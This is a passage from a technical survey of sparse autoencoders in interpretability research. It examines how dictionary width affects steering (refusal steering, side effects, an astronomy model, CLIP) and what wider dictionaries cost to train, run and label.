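The last two rows of the table show the crowding of decoder directions, which increases with width. Khan and colleagues measured crowding as the average cosine similarity between a latent's direction and its 50 nearest neighbours. Within each SAE, more crowded latents needed less steering strength.

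The explanation is that if two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of $c$, adding $\alpha$ times one of them also pushes by $\alpha c$ along the other. When neighbouring latents also encourage refusal, they add to the effect. In one test, the neighbours of easily steered latents were 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of the other latents.

The 65K SAE is much more crowded than the 16K SAE, but its latents needed the same strength on average. Khan and colleagues conclude that a latent's crowding matters relative to that of other latents in the same dictionary. The correlation between crowding and the strength needed was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, between −0.16 and −0.27. In Qwen3 8B, crowding did not predict the strength needed among latents that reached the goal. Those two models had one SAE width each.

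Crowding could still have a drawback that this experiment did not measure. With a strength of 3, the push along the nearest neighbour would average about 1.2 in the 16K SAE and 1.6 in the 65K SAE. This is harmless or even useful if the neighbour represents another part of the same concept, but it is a side effect if the neighbour represents something else.

### Side effects at 32K and 128K

The comparison of Llama Scope SAEs in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* does measure side effects. Its main purpose is to predict which latents will steer cleanly, using cheap statistics such as the length of the decoder direction and how often the latent fires. The test adds a latent's decoder direction, with a strength of 1, to the last token of a text at layer 16. It then records two things:

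- **Stability** is how consistently the push changes the model's output across texts. It is the average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between the change on each text and the mean change.
- **Collateral** is the number of latents at layer 20 that move by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the output. The count covers a fixed panel of latents that fire often.

The study measured 300 latents at each width, then picked 25 that its statistics predicted would be clean and 25 that they predicted would be messy. It steered with both groups on new texts.

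| | 32K, clean | 32K, messy | 128K, clean | 128K, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.260 | 0.222 |
| Collateral | 0.209 | 0.281 | 0.248 | 0.293 |
| Size of the change in the output | 12.8 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 13.0 |

At 32K, the predictions clearly separated the groups on collateral. At 128K, the differences in collateral and stability were both in the expected direction, but neither was statistically significant. The wider dictionary therefore made side effects harder to predict, at least with groups of this size.

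Collateral is higher at 128K in both groups, but this may not mean that steering with the wider dictionary causes more side effects, because the SAE that measures collateral at layer 20 also changed from 32K to 128K. If the wider SAE splits a concept into several latents, one change in the model can be counted as several side effects. Stability and the size of the change do not depend on the measuring SAE, and both are slightly higher at 128K. The groups are small and not random samples, so this is only weak evidence, but it gives no sign that latents from the wider dictionary steer less consistently.

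Crowding was correlated with worse side effects in two smaller models. The correlation was 0.47 with the number of later latents that changed in GPT-2 small, and −0.36 with stability in Pythia 70M. Together with the refusal experiments, this suggests that crowded latents may be easy to steer with but less precise. But none of these experiments measured both ease and precision on the same latents, and the GPT-2 and Pythia results cover only one SAE width per model.

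### Fifteen dictionaries for an astronomy model

The only comparison here with more than one trained SAE per width uses a model of galaxies instead of language. Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, studied AION-1, which takes in telescope images and data that a survey derived from them. One of its inputs is a mask that marks where the survey detected objects. Moving the mask away from a galaxy makes the model's estimate of the galaxy's brightness collapse, even though the image is unchanged.

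Kendiukhov tried to reverse the collapse by steering. The baseline direction is the difference in means, which is the average activation with the correct mask minus the average with the displaced mask. The SAE direction is built from the latents that respond most strongly to the correct mask and scaled to the same length. The score is the percentage of the lost brightness that steering restores on 192 galaxies not used in training. The table gives every dictionary's score by width, where $k$ is the average number of active latents.

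| Width | $k$ = 16 | $k$ = 32, three seeds | $k$ = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 38.7 | 62.8, 63.9, 45.5 | 63.0 |
| 8,192 | 37.4 | 31.5, 26.0, 34.2 | 53.5 |
| 32,768 | 74.7 | 54.2, 69.7, 52.2 | 36.4 |

Every dictionary restored more than a random direction of the same length, which restored 13.4%, so they all contained something relevant. Difference in means restored 64.3%, which was more than 13 of the 15 dictionaries did. Principal component analysis, another standard method, restored 68% to 73%.

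With width and $k$ held fixed, changing the seed shifted the score by up to 18.4 points. Someone who trained one dictionary of each width could therefore have found that either the narrowest or the widest scored higher, depending on the seeds. With $k$ = 32, for example, the widest dictionary's best seed scores 24 points above the narrowest's worst, while its worst seed scores 12 points below the narrowest's best.

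Differences between seeds do not explain the middle width's low scores. At $k$ = 32, all three of its dictionaries scored below all six dictionaries of the other two widths. The averages for the three widths are 57%, 31% and 59%, so scores neither rise nor fall steadily with width.

Dead latents don't explain the gap in scores either. More than 70% of the latents in the widest dictionaries with $k$ = 32 were dead, which left about 8,700 to 9,500 alive. The middle dictionaries had about 7,300 alive, so the working widths were close even though the scores were far apart.

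The only two dictionaries that beat difference in means both had the greatest width tested, so extra width may improve the chance of finding an unusually good direction. The benefit is not reliable, since another dictionary of the same width scored 36.4%. Reconstruction error did not help identify which dictionaries steered well. The dictionary with the lowest error restored 53.5%, and the one that steered best had the highest error of the fifteen. Kendiukhov tested only one layer and chose latents by when they fired rather than by their effect on the output, so a better selection might have narrowed the gaps.

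### Amplifying every active latent

Width should matter least when steering uses all the active latents at once. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, developed such a method for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their method amplifies every latent that is active on an image by the same factor and adds the resulting change to the image's activation. With $a$ for the overall strength and $e = x - \hat{x}$ for what the SAE fails to copy, the result is

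$$x + a(\hat{x} - b_{\text{pre}}) = x + a(x - b_{\text{pre}}) - a\,e$$

after which the method scales the activation back to its original length. The offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ is close to the average activation, so the middle term moves each image further from the average and exaggerates whatever is distinctive about it. That term hardly depends on the dictionary. Splitting one latent into several makes no difference to it, because all the active pieces grow together.

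Nearly all of width's effect on the result must therefore come through the last term, which is about $\sqrt{E}$ times as long as the middle term, where $E$ is the reconstruction error. A wider SAE that lowers $E$ from 0.25 to 0.20 would reduce this ratio only from 0.50 to 0.45.

A large reconstruction error can still make steering reduce accuracy. The main experiments used SAEs with 3,072 latents, each trained on images from the dataset it was tested on. Steering raised accuracy by 0.9 to 4.1 percentage points on the three main datasets. Chatzoudis and colleagues also trained one SAE on all three datasets together. With CLIP's smaller backbone, steering with this SAE raised accuracy by 3.6 points on a set of everyday objects, where its reconstruction error was about 0.21, but lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on a set of bird species, where the error was about 1.93. In these experiments, the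 effect of steering depended on how well the SAE matched the images, not on the number of latents.

### Choosing which latents to use

Most steering with SAEs uses a selected subset of latents, and the selection can greatly change the outcome. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compared four ways of selecting latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B. All four rank latents by how differently they behave on positive and negative examples of a task, but each measures that difference in its own way. Success rates for changing the sentiment of Llama's text ranged from 45% to 66%, depending on the ranking.

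Highly ranked latents were not always useful. Adding more of the top-ranked latents raised the success rate at first, but then made little difference or lowered it. In another test on Gemma, Liu and colleagues kept the top 50 latents and drew another 50 at random from those ranked 51 to 150. Some of these sets of 100 worked better than the top 100.

They suspected that splitting was partly responsible, with some pieces of a concept ranking high and others low. To address this, they take high-ranked latents and add their nearest neighbours by decoder direction, giving less weight to less similar neighbours. This resembles the averaging in the cities example, where combining several pieces reduces the push in unintended directions.

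The remedy raised the average success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking method, without making the text noticeably less fluent. The gains were mostly small, averaging 1.4 percentage points and ranging from almost nothing to 4.5. They fit the idea that splitting scatters useful directions, but suggest that splitting does only modest damage once a method already uses a hundred or more latents. The comparison varies the selection method, not the width of the SAE, so it cannot show whether neighbours matter more in wider dictionaries.

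Researchers have also disagreed about whether SAEs are good for steering. In 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues published AxBench, a benchmark that compared steering methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Prompting worked best, fine-tuning came second, and SAEs were not competitive. Later that year, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued that SAEs had performed poorly largely because of how latents were chosen. Researchers usually choose a latent by the text that activates it, but a latent that detects a concept well may have little effect on the model's output. When they kept only latents with a clear effect on the output, steering performance improved two- to threefold and came close to that of methods that learn from labelled examples. Neither study was designed to compare widths.

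Liu and colleagues' results also depend on the task. Their best SAE methods beat difference in means on sentiment in both models. But difference in means succeeded 60.3% of the time, slightly more often than any SAE method, in a test of whether Gemma follows the prompt or its own memory when the two conflict.

Much of the apparent gain from choosing which latents to steer can come from the labels used to choose them. Chatzoudis and colleagues used the true labels of similar images to decide which latents to strengthen or weaken. Accuracy on everyday objects rose by up to 21.4 points, compared with 4.1 points when they amplified all the latents. Applying the same labels directly to CLIP's activations, without an SAE, raised accuracy by 20.2 points.

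A wider dictionary offers more latents to choose from, but this helps only if the selection method can find the good ones. Khan and colleagues filtered latents by their effect on the output, much as Arad and colleagues did, in SAEs with 16K and 65K latents. The 100 latents kept from the wider SAE were no easier to steer with than the 100 from the narrower one, although they were chosen from four times as many.

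## What a wider dictionary costs to train and use

The compute needed to train an SAE grows faster than its width, because a wider dictionary has more weights and also needs more training data. Going from 16K to a million latents multiplies the compute for full training by roughly 1,000. Efficient code and newer designs reduce the compute needed, but the main design built for this purpose reconstructs activations less accurately at a given width. Describing the latents takes little compute by comparison, and steering with a known latent takes the same amount at any width.

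### Weights and operations

The encoder and the decoder each have $n \times d$ weights, so an SAE has about $2nd$ in total. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token: a multiplication and an addition to compute the output, and about twice as much work to compute the gradients. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, use the same estimate. For $T$ training tokens, the total is

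$$C \approx 6 \times 2nd \times T = 12\,n\,d\,T$$

The table applies this to four Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, where $d$ is 2,304.

| Width | Weights | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 75 million | 4 billion | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| 65K | 302 million | 8 billion | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 262K | 1.2 billion | 8 billion | 5.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1M | 4.8 billion | 16 billion | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

The language model has 2.6 billion weights, so the widest SAE is almost twice as large as the model, although it covers only one layer.

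Training one SAE of moderate width takes a manageable amount of compute. Lieberum and colleagues processed each batch of 4,096 tokens for a 131K SAE in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that rate, 8 billion tokens would take about a day. Training a full suite takes much more compute, because they released over 2,000 SAEs, counting every level of sparsity.

For small dictionaries, training time rises more slowly than the number of operations. In timings from *Beyond SAEs* on Pythia 160M, making the dictionary four times as wide tripled the training time of a ReLU SAE. At the largest of the three widths timed, a Matryoshka SAE took 44% longer to train than a BatchTopK SAE.

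### Tokens to convergence

In their GPT-4 experiments, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grows as about $n^{0.65}$, slightly faster than in GPT-2. Since the cost per token is proportional to $n$, the total cost grows as

$$C \propto n \times n^{0.65} = n^{1.65}$$

Each doubling of width roughly triples the training compute but, at 32 active latents, removes only about 11% of the reconstruction error above the floor. An SAE 64 times as wide needs about 15 times as many training tokens and 955 times as much compute. Gemma Scope's million-latent SAEs were trained on only four times as many tokens as its 16K-latent ones, so they took 256 times as much compute.

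The exponent is uncertain. Gao and colleagues describe the individual fits as noisy, especially for GPT-4, because they tried only widely spaced learning rates and the number of tokens depends on the learning rate. They also point out that the trend must break at some width, because each latent learns from fewer and fewer examples if tokens grow more slowly than latents. With a fixed number of active latents, the examples per latent fall as $n^{-0.35}$, so a 64-fold wider SAE has less than a quarter as many per latent.

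Templeton and colleagues chose the training length for their 34M SAE to minimize loss within a fixed compute budget. As the budget grew, the best number of latents rose somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. Under this rule, training compute grows a little more slowly than the square of the width.

### Sparse kernels

The estimate of $12nd$ operations per token assumes that the computer multiplies every weight, even when most latents are zero. It consists of six matrix products of $2nd$ operations each. Two apply the encoder and decoder, and the other four compute the gradients for the encoder weights, the decoder weights, the latents and the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$.

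Gao and colleagues wrote kernels, low-level programs for the processor, that skip the zeros in four of these products. They also greatly reduce the computation for a fifth, the offset's gradient, by summing over the batch before multiplying. The encoder's product must still be computed in full, because a TopK SAE needs all the latents to find the $k$ largest. This leaves $2nd$ operations, a reduction of up to six times.

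The saving reduces compute at every width but hardly changes how fast compute grows with width. The remaining product is proportional to $n$, so an SAE 64 times as wide still takes roughly 1,000 times as much compute to train to convergence.

Memory also becomes a problem as the dictionary gets wider. Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens in most experiments. For a batch that size, the encoder of a 16-million-latent SAE produces about 2.2 trillion numbers before it sets most of them to zero. They split their largest SAE into 512 parts to train it, and estimate that a simple implementation could be ten times slower at that scale.

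### What large training runs spent

Dividing training tokens by width gives a rough idea of how thoroughly an SAE was trained.

| SAE | Width | Training tokens | Tokens per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, narrowest | 16K | 4 billion | 244,000 |
| Gemma Scope, widest | 1M | 16 billion | 15,000 |
| SAEBench, widest | 65K | 500 million | 7,600 |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4 | 16M | 40 billion | 2,400 |
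| Vafaii and colleagues, widest | 524K | 50 million | 95 |

The GPT-4 SAE was trained on a hundredth as many tokens per latent as Gemma Scope's narrowest SAEs, yet 93% of its latents stayed alive.

An ordinary encoder spends as much compute on a dead latent as on a live one. Anthropic's 34M SAE had only 12 million live latents by the end of training, so almost two-thirds of that compute was then being wasted. If training compute grows as $n^{1.65}$, an SAE with 12 million latents, all live, would have needed less than a fifth as much compute to train to convergence. The loss term that Gao and colleagues use to revive dead latents adds only about 10% to the compute, so it is well worth using at this scale.

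Whether a latent looks dead also depends on the text. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran a 131K Gemma Scope SAE on 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens. On average, 15% of its latents never fired, compared with 1% on text closer to the SAE's training data. On the web text, about 30% of the latents fired 200 times or fewer, compared with about 10% in a 16K SAE. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the wider SAE had learned more latents specific to its training data. Some of the extra width may be of little use on other text.

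Gemma Scope as a whole used over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, according to Lieberum and colleagues. Google DeepMind (2024) puts the figure at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. The project also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, roughly 20 million gigabytes. Gemma 2 9B's activations for 8 billion tokens, at one position in one layer, take up about 100 tebibytes. A wider SAE needs more storage only if it is trained on more tokens, and SAEs of different widths can share the same files. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing the activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again.

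For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues also trained dictionaries that cover several layers at once. With ordinary code, the compute needed to train these grows with the square of the number of layers. A version of Gao's kernels made compute grow roughly linearly, but the number of weights still grows with the square.

### Switch SAEs

Sparse kernels leave the encoder's matrix product untouched. A Switch SAE makes it smaller by dividing the dictionary into separate small SAEs, called experts, and using only one of them on each token. Mudide and colleagues adapted the idea from language models that route each token to one part of a layer. It works as follows:

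1. A small network, the router, computes a probability for each of the $N$ experts from the activation $x$.
2. The expert with the highest probability, $i$, receives the activation. The others do nothing.
3. This expert works like an ordinary TopK SAE. It encodes the activation, keeps its $k$ largest latents and decodes them.
4. The model multiplies the expert's output by the router's probability $p_i$ and adds the offset back:

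$$\hat{x} = p_i\,E_i(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Multiplying by $p_i$ lets the reconstruction error train the router as well as the expert. Without a further constraint, the router could send nearly everything to a few experts, so the loss includes a second term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the share of tokens that expert $i$ receives and $P_i$ is its average probability. The term is 1 when all the experts receive equal shares and $N$ when one receives everything.

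If an SAE's $n$ latents are split among $N$ experts and each token is sent to one of them, processing a token uses about $2nd/N$ weights plus $Nd$ for the router, where $d$ is the width of the model's activations. A million-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B with 64 experts would have 16,384 latents in each. Each token would then use about 75 million weights, as many as in an ordinary 16K SAE, and the router would add only 0.2%. All 4.8 billion weights would still need to be stored.

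#### The extra latents

Mudide and colleagues tested Switch SAEs mainly on GPT-2 small, with about 820 million training tokens. To reach the same reconstruction error, a Switch SAE often needed only a tenth of the compute that a TopK SAE did. But it needed more latents, because it was less accurate at the same width. This accuracy gap narrowed as the dictionaries grew.

One reason is that several experts have to learn the same concept, because concepts don't divide neatly among them. Between 5% and 10% of the latents in Switch SAEs had a near-duplicate (cosine similarity above 0.9), while TopK SAEs had essentially none.

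In a test on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents and eight experts, the Switch SAE left 4.5% of the variance unexplained and the TopK SAE left 3.9%. If error falls with width at the rates Zaher and colleagues found for this model, a TopK SAE with a third to a half as many latents would match the Switch SAE. The eightfold saving would then shrink to about two to four times. This is a rough calculation from a single pair of SAEs.

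The Switch SAE worked less well outside the residual stream. At one feedforward layer of GPT-2, replacing the activations with its reconstruction avoided only 70% of the damage caused by setting them to zero, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE.

Mudide and colleagues did not test probing or steering, but they warn that duplicates could make steering harder. Duplicates could also hurt a probe that uses one latent. If a concept has latents in three experts, each fires only on tokens that the router sends to its expert, so any one of them misses many cases. Feature splitting causes the same problem in an ordinary wide SAE. A Switch SAE might therefore reduce the compute a wider dictionary needs without making the added width more useful for probing.

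### Reusing data and existing SAEs

Other methods need less data or fewer training runs. *Group-SAE* (2024) reduces the number of runs needed to cover a whole language model by training SAEs for groups of layers instead of individual layers. For chat models, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned the SAEs of the matching base models on conversations, which converged faster than training new SAEs from scratch. This works because most latents remain useful after chat training.

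An SAE can also be trained on the same activations more than once. Gao and colleagues trained their ReLU baselines for eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens, while Templeton and colleagues used a single pass. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) treats the number of different activations and the total number of training examples as separate variables, and reports, for each dictionary size, a range in which the benefit levels off. Repetition reduces the number of activations that must be generated and stored, but training the SAE takes just as much compute per example.

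### Training on one domain

An SAE trained only on text from one domain, such as medicine or law, might represent that domain's rare concepts without a very wide dictionary. In Claude, a concept had an even chance of getting its own latent when its frequency was about one divided by the number of live latents. Suppose a medical concept appears once in 10 million tokens of general text but once in 100,000 tokens of medical text. By this rule, a general SAE would need about 10 million live latents for an even chance of representing it, while a medical SAE would need about 100,000. With training compute growing as $n^{1.65}$, the general SAE would take about 2,000 times as much compute to train.

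This works only if the frequency in the SAE's own training text is what matters, which the Claude experiment could not show. Even then, a medical SAE would have few latents for other subjects. It would suit someone who wants to detect drug interactions in medical notes, but not someone looking for unexpected behaviour across many kinds of text. Fine-tuning a general SAE, as McDougall and colleagues did for chat, may be a reasonable compromise.

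### Running the SAE

Encoding one token takes about $2nd$ operations. For a million-latent SAE on Gemma 2 2B, that is 4.8 billion, almost as many as the roughly 5.2 billion the language model itself uses. Reading all the latents at one layer would therefore nearly double the computation. A 16K SAE would add about 1.5%.

Once the useful latents have been found, most uses don't need the others. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, each latent depends only on its own row of the encoder, so a probe with five latents needs five rows, whatever the width. A TopK SAE has to compute all the latents to find the largest ones, unless a fixed threshold replaces the TopK step after training. Steering by adding a decoder direction needs only one vector of $d$ numbers. A wider SAE therefore mainly increases the resources needed for training and for finding useful latents.

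Methods that choose latents in several steps take more compute to run. *Beyond SAEs* timed encoding in its widest dictionary for Pythia 160M. Matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time, took about 130 times as long as BatchTopK, and the paper's own method took about 34 times as long. For BeFOND, Vafaii and colleagues found that probing accuracy peaks within the first few steps, while the RAVEL score generally improves with more steps, so probing should need less of this extra compute.

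### Labelling the latents

People can't read examples for a million latents, so a language model has to write and test the latents' descriptions, as in SAEBench's automated interpretability test. Paulo and colleagues use Llama 3.1 70B and show it forty short passages per latent. The table gives costs per million latents, based on their 2024 estimates, with 100 test passages per latent.

| Step | Cost in US dollars |
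|---|---|
| Writing the descriptions | 200 |
| Scoring by text similarity | 500 |
| Scoring whole passages (detection) | 5,900 |
| Scoring marked tokens (fuzzing) | 6,800 |
| Predicting each token's activation separately (simulation) | 187,000 |

The first figure looks low, because forty passages of 32 tokens come to 1,280 tokens per latent, which would cost over $400 at the price implied by the scoring estimates. Even so, checking the descriptions costs far more than writing them. The research group EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

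These costs grow in proportion to width, more slowly than the cost of training. At the 2024 prices, detection scores for a 16-million-latent SAE would cost about 100,000 dollars. The compute needed to find examples grows faster. If the rarest latents fire about once every $n$ tokens, collecting forty examples of each takes about $40n$ tokens, and the compute needed to encode each token also grows with $n$. The total compute for the search therefore grows as $n^2$, although for a million-latent SAE on Gemma 2 2B it would be only about a thousandth of the training compute.

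*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) avoids this search. It fine-tunes a language model to describe a latent from its decoder direction alone, inserting that direction into the model's activations as the model processes a short, fixed prompt. Describing a rare latent should therefore take no more compute than describing a common one. But a decoder direction does not show when a latent fires, so the description would not reveal where feature absorption keeps the latent from firing.

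Putting more effort into explaining each latent has had mixed results. *SAGE* (2026) uses an agent that proposes several explanations, designs texts to test them and revises the explanations. It reports clearly more accurate descriptions than earlier methods. In the forum post *Automating interpretability with agents*, however, an agent scored 82%, compared with 84% for EleutherAI's standard software and 58% for human experts. The post describes this as weak evidence that splitting, absorption and mixed meanings in the latents themselves limit the scores.

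Many projects can avoid most of the work of describing latents. Someone with labelled examples of a concept can use them to rank the latents, then describe only the best few. A search for unknown patterns requires describing far more latents, so a wider dictionary adds the most work to this kind of project.
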